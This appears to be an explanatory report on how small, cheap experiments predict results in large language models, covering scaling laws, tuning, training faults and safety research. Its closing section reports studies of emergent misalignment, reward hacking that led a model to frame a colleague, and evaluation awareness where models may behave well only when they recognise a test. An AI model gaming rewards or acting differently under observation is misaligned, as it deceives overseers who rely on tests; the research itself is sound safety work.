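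The comparison with general-purpose models is uneven, because the tiny model needs separate training for each kind of puzzle and can't answer a question in English. Its ARC-AGI training also included the worked examples (but not the answers) from the test puzzles, and it chooses each final answer by a vote over its predictions for as many as 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle. Frontier models have since passed its scores by a wide margin. The result shows that a good design can make a tiny model competitive on a task with fixed rules and easily generated practice material. The design has had far less visible influence on large language models than Muon has.

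### Letting agents run the experiments

When each run costs less than a dollar, the researcher's time becomes the main expense. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that has an AI agent run the experiments. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics card and measures the loss on text the model hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the loss fell and discards it otherwise, then tries another. That allows about 100 experiments overnight. Each would cost about 18 cents on an H100 at the Muon run's hourly rate, not counting the cost of the agent.

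Karpathy let an agent work in this way for about two days on nanochat, a small chatbot project he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on a larger model than the one the agent had experimented on. Most of the changes were adjustments to existing settings and small corrections, so the result is better evidence that agents can tune a model than that they can invent something like Muon.

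The run also gives a failure rate, which Barnett's data lacks. About 3% of the changes worked, or one in 35. At 18 cents a test, each success costs about $6. At the same success rate, a team using 18-day runs would need 630 days for each success. A high failure rate is practical only when each test is very small, so the method depends on small runs predicting the results of larger ones.

Running so many tests also creates a statistical problem. Training runs that differ only in their random numbers end with slightly different losses, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. If that happens 1% of the time, 700 attempts will produce about seven false successes, which is a lot compared with 20 real ones. Karpathy's test on a larger model is a reasonable safeguard, and repeating each promising run with new random numbers would be another.

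Agents that attempt whole research projects started out less reliable. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, which proposed ideas, ran small training experiments and wrote them up for less than $15 a paper. When outside researchers tried it, 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the strongest run on frontier models, so a small team that wants one usually has to rent it from a large lab.

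## When does a result from a small model hold for a large one?

A small experiment can usually show which of two model designs is better, as long as the researchers have tuned both thoroughly. It is a poor guide to a large model's score on a particular task, and it can miss faults that build up only in models with many layers. For example, the Muon optimizer kept part of its advantage in much larger models, but only after Moonshot fixed problems that had not appeared in the small runs.

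People who build large models tend to distrust small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google for the view that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Some of those ideas do stop working in larger models. In other cases, the small experiment was misleading because its models were badly tuned.

### How researchers estimate a scaling law

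Researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of text, record the pretraining loss of each, and look for the formula that fits all the results best. The most common one is

loss = *L*₀ + *P* ÷ *p*^*r* + *D* ÷ *d*^*s*

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* the number of training tokens and *L*₀ again the floor. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little text. A program searches for the five constants (*L*₀, *P*, *r*, *D* and *s*) that bring the formula closest to the measurements.

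*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists constants that Epoch AI fitted to one well-known set of training runs: *L*₀ = 1.817, *P* = 482, *r* = 0.3478, *D* = 2,085 and *s* = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53.

Training takes about 6 × *p* × *d* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against text. If it makes the best trade at every budget, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute^(−*rs*/(*r* + *s*)). With Epoch AI's constants, *rs*/(*r* + *s*) is 0.178. The team that made the runs had published slightly different constants, which give 0.155. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used that value to argue that models trained on small budgets will converge with those trained on large ones.

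### Why the two best-known early studies disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that when compute grows tenfold, the best model has 5.4 times as many parameters and trains on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow 3.2 times. GPT-3 and other models whose developers had followed the first study were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

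Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song reproduced both answers to within about a hundredth, using five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, just by counting the parameters both ways.

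Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used over 900 training runs to find two more causes of the discrepancy between Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's. They tracked the exponent that links the best model size to compute, which is 0.5 in Hoffmann's law. Kaplan's method, without a correction that his team applied afterwards, gave 0.84 on one dataset. Counting the model's last layer lowered this to 0.71. Kaplan's warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, more than some of the small models needed for their whole training. Shortening it brought the exponent to 0.60. Choosing the batch size (the amount of text per training step) and the learning rate separately for each model size then brought it to 0.50. All three mistakes did the most harm in the smallest models.

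### Thousands of tiny models

Researchers concluded that scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the problem was instead too little tuning. The team, from New York University and Meta, trained 3,814 models in its main experiment, at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice the one before.

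For every run, a program drew the learning rate, batch size and five other hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. The team fitted the formula to the best results from the four smallest model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. They used the 67- and 134-million-parameter models to choose between methods and kept the 268-million-parameter models for a final test.

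With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the poorly tuned runs still added too much noise to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions for larger models were poor, and with 256 they were accurate. Other choices refined the law but weren't needed to recognise it. For instance, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the final test by 98%.

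Lourie and colleagues also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law. This is compatible with the findings of Pearce and Song, who asked a different question. Laws based on different counts can each fit the loss well and still give different advice on how large a model to build.

Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

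But the 0.1-bit band is wide. At four to five characters per token, it is roughly 0.3 in the loss units used for the formula, while a useful change to a model's design may lower the loss by only 0.02. A configuration inside the band can therefore still be too poor for comparing two designs. The share of good configurations also rose with model size at the other thresholds the team tried, so the trend is more reliable than the 28.1% figure.

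The team also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters. Seven hyperparameters may behave like two if most have little effect near the best configuration or if their effects overlap. The effective number fell to one as models grew. By the team's formula, a search that takes 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three.

### What the small runs cost

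Under a balanced scaling law, training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of model size. A 1-billion-parameter model is about 32 times the size of a 34-million-parameter one, and 32² is 1,024. One run at 1 billion parameters takes about as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 at 4 million.

By the same arithmetic, the 3,494 runs the team used to fit its law took about as much compute as 1.2 runs at 1 billion parameters. The larger models it used to check the law took the equivalent of another 6.5. These figures count operations. Very small models use a graphics card inefficiently, so the saving in hours is probably smaller. Lourie and colleagues say a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one card. If each took the full hour, the 867 runs at that size would take nine days on a typical academic group's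 four cards.

### A test on a question that took years to settle

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on a real design choice. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model to keep them in a stable range. The original 2017 design, post-norm, adds each layer's output to a running total and then normalizes the total. Pre-norm instead gives each layer a normalized copy of the total and leaves the total itself unnormalized. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. As late as 2019, an influential study found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data.

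The team trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models at three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters), using about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. It fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest.

- Had the search come close to the best settings? It had for both designs, but good settings were rarer for post-norm.
- Did tuning get easier with size? It did so clearly for pre-norm and only slightly for post-norm, where many runs still ended at a poor loss.
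- Did models with the same loss have the same abilities? Models of both designs fell on the same line when the team plotted benchmark accuracy against loss.
- Did a scaling law appear? The pre-norm law predicted the largest models very well, and the post-norm law did so less well.

Pre-norm had the better law over the sizes tested, which agrees with current practice, but reaching that verdict took some judgement. When the team let each design have its own floor, the formula predicted that post-norm would win at sizes larger than any they had trained. When both designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm partly because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. They also knew the right answer in advance, and a method that leaves room for judgement is easier to steer towards a known answer. An open question would be a harder test of the method.

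The third question matters most for small teams. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss seem to have much the same abilities, even if nobody can predict when a given ability will appear. If so, a researcher can compare designs on loss alone, because a design that needs less compute to reach any given loss also needs less to reach the abilities that come with it.

### How far the law can reach

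The scaling law predicted models eight times larger than any it was fitted to. Much longer extrapolations are unreliable because they magnify small errors. Lourie and colleagues calculate this effect for the simplest case, where researchers know the floor and measure four sizes, each twice the last. A 1% error in the loss above the floor at the largest measured size shifts the prediction for a model twice that size by 1%. By the same formula, the shift is 2.2% for a model 32 times larger and 4.3% for one about 4,000 times larger.

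In practice nobody knows the floor, and that uncertainty is a bigger problem. When the team fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the estimates agreed near the data but gave very different floors. Similarly, the two sets of constants for Hoffmann's runs both predict a loss of 2.53 at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, but at 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's constants give 1.88 and the original ones give 1.79. That 0.09 gap is several times larger than the improvement from a typical new design.

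Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design only because it has the lowest predicted loss at a very large size. They suggest measuring a few widely separated sizes and trusting the comparison at sizes near those measured.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Settings tuned on a small model can fail when copied directly to a large one, because the best learning rate usually changes with size. Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer. AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, so if the previous layer becomes four times as wide and the changes all push the unit's output in the same direction, the output moves four times as far at each step.

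Maximal update parametrization (muP) corrects for this. It divides the learning rate for the weights between wide layers by the width and rescales the starting weights to match, so the same learning rate stays close to the best one as the model widens. Yang and colleagues introduced this way of transferring settings in 2021. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion, nearly 170 times larger, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The original method dealt mainly with width, but later work has extended it to depth, batch size and length of training.

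Another approach is to find the best training settings at several small sizes and fit a formula to them. Porian and colleagues tuned models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate, and used them for models of up to 901 million. When they checked the largest model, the predicted settings were close to the best. Good settings lowered the loss a lot in small models but only a little in larger ones, which agrees with Lourie and colleagues' finding that larger models are less sensitive to their settings.

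Lourie and colleagues were less successful at predicting in detail how the best settings change with model size. They tried several formulas, but none worked consistently, and one that ignored size was hard to beat. They find this reassuring, because a large model seems to tolerate settings that are slightly off. They tested models only up to 268 million parameters, though, so a company about to spend $100 million on a training run would want to check at larger sizes.

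### Designs whose advantage grows with compute

A fair comparison at a small size can still understate how much compute a new design would save at a large one. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as *C*^(−*a*) for an old design and as *C*^(−*b*) for a new one, where *C* is compute. The factor by which the new design saves compute then grows as *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the saving is the same at every size, and a small experiment measures it correctly. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, the saving grows 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A new design that was 30% less efficient than the old one at 10¹⁷ operations would then be 11 times as efficient at 10²³.

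Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, depends on scale. They used models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above the floor. They estimated by extrapolation that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

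Most later improvements, by contrast, helped small and large models about equally. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four changes made to the transformer since 2017, including a new activation function and a new way of encoding word order, the older version lagged by about the same factor at every size. The choice between two common optimizers also made a roughly constant difference. A small team that tests a modest change to a transformer can therefore expect its result to hold, at least roughly, for larger models. The combined effect of several changes is harder to predict. Multiplying the separate gains in the study predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

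They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped rich developers most. They estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms might have made training only about 20 times more efficient since 2012. At the compute levels of leading models in 2023, they estimate that training became 3,360 times more efficient, and that 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and from Hoffmann's better balance of parameters and text.

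The direction of this finding is more convincing than the numbers. A loss of 3.4 above the floor means the model gave the right token a probability of about half a percent, so the measured models were very weak. The 3,360 figure comes from the kind of long extrapolation that Lourie and colleagues warn about, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so part of the growing gap may reflect tuning.

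Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones, so a team working only at small sizes would discard it. But a design that does well in large models can also first show promise in a small experiment, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes and as happened with the transformer. Testing at two or three sizes gives a team some chance of noticing that an advantage grows with model size.

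### Faults that appear only in large models

Some designs work well until the model has many layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, so information from the early layers can pass through to the end unchanged. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single list with several parallel ones, usually four. Before each layer, the model mixes the lists using weights it learns during training.

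In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model with 27 billion parameters using hyper-connections. The loss suddenly jumped after about 12,000 training steps. The team multiplied together the mixing weights of all the layers and found that the model could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000.

This would be hard to see in small models because the amplification compounds with each layer. If each mixing step amplified the signal by 14%, Lourie and colleagues' smallest standard model, which has two layers with two steps each, would amplify it 1.7-fold. Their largest, with 16 layers, would amplify it 66-fold, and a 30-layer model would amplify it about 2,600-fold.

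To prevent this, DeepSeek required the mixing weights in every row and every column to be non-negative and add up to 1. Each new list is then a weighted average of the old ones, and an average can't be larger than the largest number that went into it. Combining two such steps gives another weighted average, so the signal can't grow however many layers the model has. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification fell from 3,000 to about 1.6. It stayed above 1 because the software meets the requirement only approximately. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary connections, and the improvement shrank only slightly as the model grew from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters.

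At 27 billion parameters, the original version still scored 63.0 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 59.0 for ordinary connections and 63.4 for DeepSeek's version. Xie and colleagues don't report how the original version behaved in their smaller models, so the size at which the trouble starts is unclear.

A later study shows how a medium-sized experiment could mislead a team. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the design in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Averaged over five benchmarks, ordinary connections scored 52.4, DeepSeek's version 55.0, and DeepSeek's version without its limit on mixing 56.2. A team choosing by score at that size would pick the version without the limit, which risks amplifying signals in deeper models. Zhang and colleagues instead removed the mixing and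 kept only the learned weights for reading from and writing to the lists. A version of this kind scored 55.4.

DeepSeek could understand the problem because it measured the amplification directly instead of waiting for the loss to jump. A small team can make the same measurement. It can also train a narrow model with many layers, which takes much less compute than a wide one of the same depth. But some faults, like Muon's trouble with attention scores, may appear only in much larger models.

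### Abilities that arrive late

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Tests on small models can't predict a sharp rise of this last kind, because scores stay flat until it happens.

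The 39% comes from a single set of experiments, and the pattern can change with how researchers set up a test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and then fell in Gadre's data but improved steadily in a second study that used a different number of answer choices.

Some sudden jumps in scores come from the scoring method. If a 20-step answer earns credit only when every step is right, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 1% to 36%, so a gradual improvement in skill can seem sudden. Measuring the probability that a model gives to the right answer can reveal the gradual improvement much earlier. But Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite work in which some abilities arrived suddenly however the researchers scored them.

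This matters more for deciding whether a large model will be able to do a particular job than for comparing designs, where loss is enough. It also matters for safety-related behaviour, which a small model may be too weak to show.

### Comparing training data

Loss stops being a fair measure when researchers compare training texts instead of model designs. They have to measure every model's loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can change which training text looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho give an example with two training sets and a question-answering test. One set seemed to give better answers for the same loss when they measured loss on web pages, and the other did when they measured it on programming code. They therefore restrict their 2026 method to changes in the model and leave training data for future work.

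Ranking small models by their test scores is a fairly good way to predict which training text will produce the better larger model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 different training texts, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It compared pairs of texts using the models' scores on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80% of pairs, the text that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training at 150 million parameters takes about 2% of the compute needed at 1 billion. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

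Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the right answers improved the predictions further. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, this method picked the better text more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large run's compute. Other benchmarks remained hard to predict at any size.

An 80% success rate on pairs doesn't mean an 80% chance of finding the best of 25 texts, because the best text has to beat all the others. Some of the errors were probably near ties, since the scores of otherwise identical 1-billion-parameter runs could vary by about 2 points. And 1 billion parameters is still small, so the study is weak evidence of whether the same text would win at 100 billion.

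### How well each kind of claim transfers

| Claim from a small experiment | How well it transfers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change makes a transformer more efficient | Usually well, though the gain can shrink | Four changes since 2017 gave a steady gain at all sizes tested (Gundlach and colleagues); Muon's gain fell from about 30% to 10% (Wen and colleagues) |
| One design is better than another | Well, if both are thoroughly tuned | Small runs recovered the advantage of pre-norm (Lourie and colleagues) |
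| A new architecture saves a certain amount of compute | The direction often holds, but the amount doesn't | The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| These training settings are the best | Well, after a correction for size | Settings from models of up to 108 million parameters worked at 901 million (Porian and colleagues) |
| A larger model will have this loss | Well at 8 times the size, poorly far beyond | Estimates of the floor vary widely (Lourie and colleagues) |
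| Training will be stable | Poorly | Hyper-connections amplified signals up to 3,000-fold at 27 billion parameters (Xie and colleagues) |
| One training text is better than another | Fairly well up to 1 billion parameters | The small models picked the winner in about 80% of pairs (Magnusson and colleagues) |
| A larger model will reach this score on a task | Often poorly | 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably (Lourie, Hu and Cho) |

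## What do small models reveal about the behaviour and safety of frontier systems?

Researchers can use small models to show that a safety problem is possible and to test ways of detecting or fixing it. Small models are much less useful for judging whether a frontier model is free of the problem, because some behaviours are weak or absent in small models but strong in large ones.

### Why safety researchers use open-weight models

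Outsiders can send prompts to a hosted model but can't see inside it. With an open-weight model, they can also read its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), alter them while the model writes, and fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the work, which is often cheap. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 15 models, used about 30 hours of graphics-card time, which would cost about $130 even at twice the hourly price of the Muon run.

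In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved on unrelated tests. To study the cause without Claude's weights or the details of its training, AISI rebuilt the experiment with open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). It published the resulting models, which it calls "model organisms" after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Many of the models in this kind of research have 14 to 32 billion parameters, so they need a gaming card or a workstation.

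### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model. They fine-tuned the model on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

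Later that year, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with about half a billion parameters, which any recent phone could run. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. They also found that a very small change to a model was enough to cause the effect. The change adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, so 8,192 new numbers alter a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights.

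Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. The misalignment appeared again, but it was not consistently accompanied by the sudden shift in the added numbers that Turner and colleagues had reported as a sign of its onset. Forty examples of good advice removed the misalignment and initially seemed to stop further bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team evened out the lengths, bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again.

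In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI confirmed emergent misalignment in the company's own models. They produced it in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The effect therefore occurs in large commercial models as well as small ones, although GPT-4o and o3-mini are now far behind the frontier. Researchers first discovered it in a large model, and small models later helped to explain it.

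### How the effect changes with size

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The table shows how much insecure code lowered the score compared with secure code, in two training runs that differed only in their random numbers.

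| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

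Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs. The correlation between size and the drop in score was 0.67, and the smallest models barely changed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models got significantly worse, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This is partly unsurprising, since bad medical advice is close in subject to test questions about harming people. Still, a small model that seems unaffected by one kind of bad training can be affected by another.

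Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in versions of GPT-4o that differed only in scale, with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the full model's pretraining compute. The smallest gave incoherent and apparently misaligned answers whether their fine-tuning examples were right or wrong, probably because of their low ability. Above that level, the effect generally grew with size. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to generalize what they learn.

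Golechha and colleagues' results are less consistent. In their main experiment, all four models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but only some became misaligned as a result. A 7-billion-parameter model was among the worst. After one version of the training, it framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test. The 120-billion-parameter model barely changed, and in one setting it became better behaved. But OpenAI had already put that model through its own post-training, so the models differed in prior training as well as size.

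Misalignment rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 40.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after training on risky financial advice, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% for three other fine-tuned models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the same answers can yield a substantially different rate if the judge or cutoff changes.

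### Inner workings

Interpretability is the study of how a model computes its answers. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, worked first on tiny models and later on large ones. It is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, and in 2023 Anthropic researchers showed that many of them did in a one-layer model.

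Wang and colleagues applied the tool to GPT-4o, with a list of 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested whether these features caused the misbehaviour. The feature they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The finding from the one-layer model, that a feature can stand for a recognisable concept, therefore held in a model many thousands of times larger. Subtracting the feature may also be a way to correct this kind of misalignment.

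A related finding has held up less well. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on different bad datasets shifts a model's activations in nearly the same direction, which would let one correction work for all of them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on models of about 32 billion parameters in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

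This failure came from changing the dataset, not the model's size. Li and colleagues trace it partly to format. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. They also found a way to predict the damage before fine-tuning. The further a prompt's activations in the original model were from the average activations of the training prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

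Other findings have not been tested in much larger models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked how a component that attends to the previous token developed during training in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It developed in much the same way in all of them, but earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. It is unknown whether that trend continues in models a thousand times larger. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question for the whole field.

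### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave well only when it recognises a test, and a good result would then not predict how it behaves with real users.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably* reports that models' ability to tell test prompts from ordinary ones rises smoothly with size. The study used a probe, which finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates the two kinds of prompt and then scores new prompts along it. It measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across models of 270 million to 70 billion parameters, the signal grew as a power of model size. But the study left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, on the grounds that they might have seen the test questions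 in training.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back to the analysis and found no sign that it had memorized the questions. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Probe's AUROC | Where the signal peaks (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | Correct when asked |
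|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
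| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As models grew, the signal weakened in Gemma and rose and fell in Qwen. With 400 prompts, guessing would usually score within 5 percentage points of 50%, so about half of these models did no better than chance when asked. In Qwen and Gemma, the signal was strongest in the late layers of the smaller models but much earlier in the largest, so a tool that monitored the late layers because they worked best in a 3-billion-parameter model could miss it in a 32-billion-parameter one.

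Open-weight models also rarely say unprompted that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers to an honesty test from each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that the model had noticed the test. The models may still have been able to notice. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open-weight models labelled transcripts as test or real use with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81.

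Frontier models mention tests far more often than the open-weight models do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo's scenarios were elaborate and designed to tempt the model, which explains part of the gap with the open-weight models. The rise between the two OpenAI models is harder to explain this way, because they faced the same scenarios. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than the company's earlier models. Such counts are probably too low, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness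 into words.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its scenarios was not substantial evidence either way about how well aligned the model is. OpenAI sought better evidence by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. That is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out that Astra sometimes suspected a test without writing it down.

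### What a negative result is worth

The rule for updating on evidence shows why seeing a behaviour in a small model means more than not seeing it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the frontier model has the behaviour ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a frontier model has some fault. Suppose also that a small model would show the fault 30% of the time if the frontier model had it, and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding the fault in the small model raises the probability that the frontier model has it to 94%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 42%. A negative result is stronger evidence when the behaviour takes little ability, because a small model is then more likely to show it. If the small model would show the fault 90% of the time when the frontier model had it, not finding it would lower the probability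 to 9%.

Tests on small models alone could miss emergent misalignment from insecure code. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's models below 70 billion parameters, only one run of one model showed a significant effect. A researcher who saw only those results could reasonably have put the effect down to chance.

Positive results also have limits. In most of these experiments, the researchers caused the fault on purpose, so it would have appeared whether or not any frontier model had it. The experiments showed that narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour, but not how often a large lab's ordinary training does so. Each lab has to test its own models to find that out.

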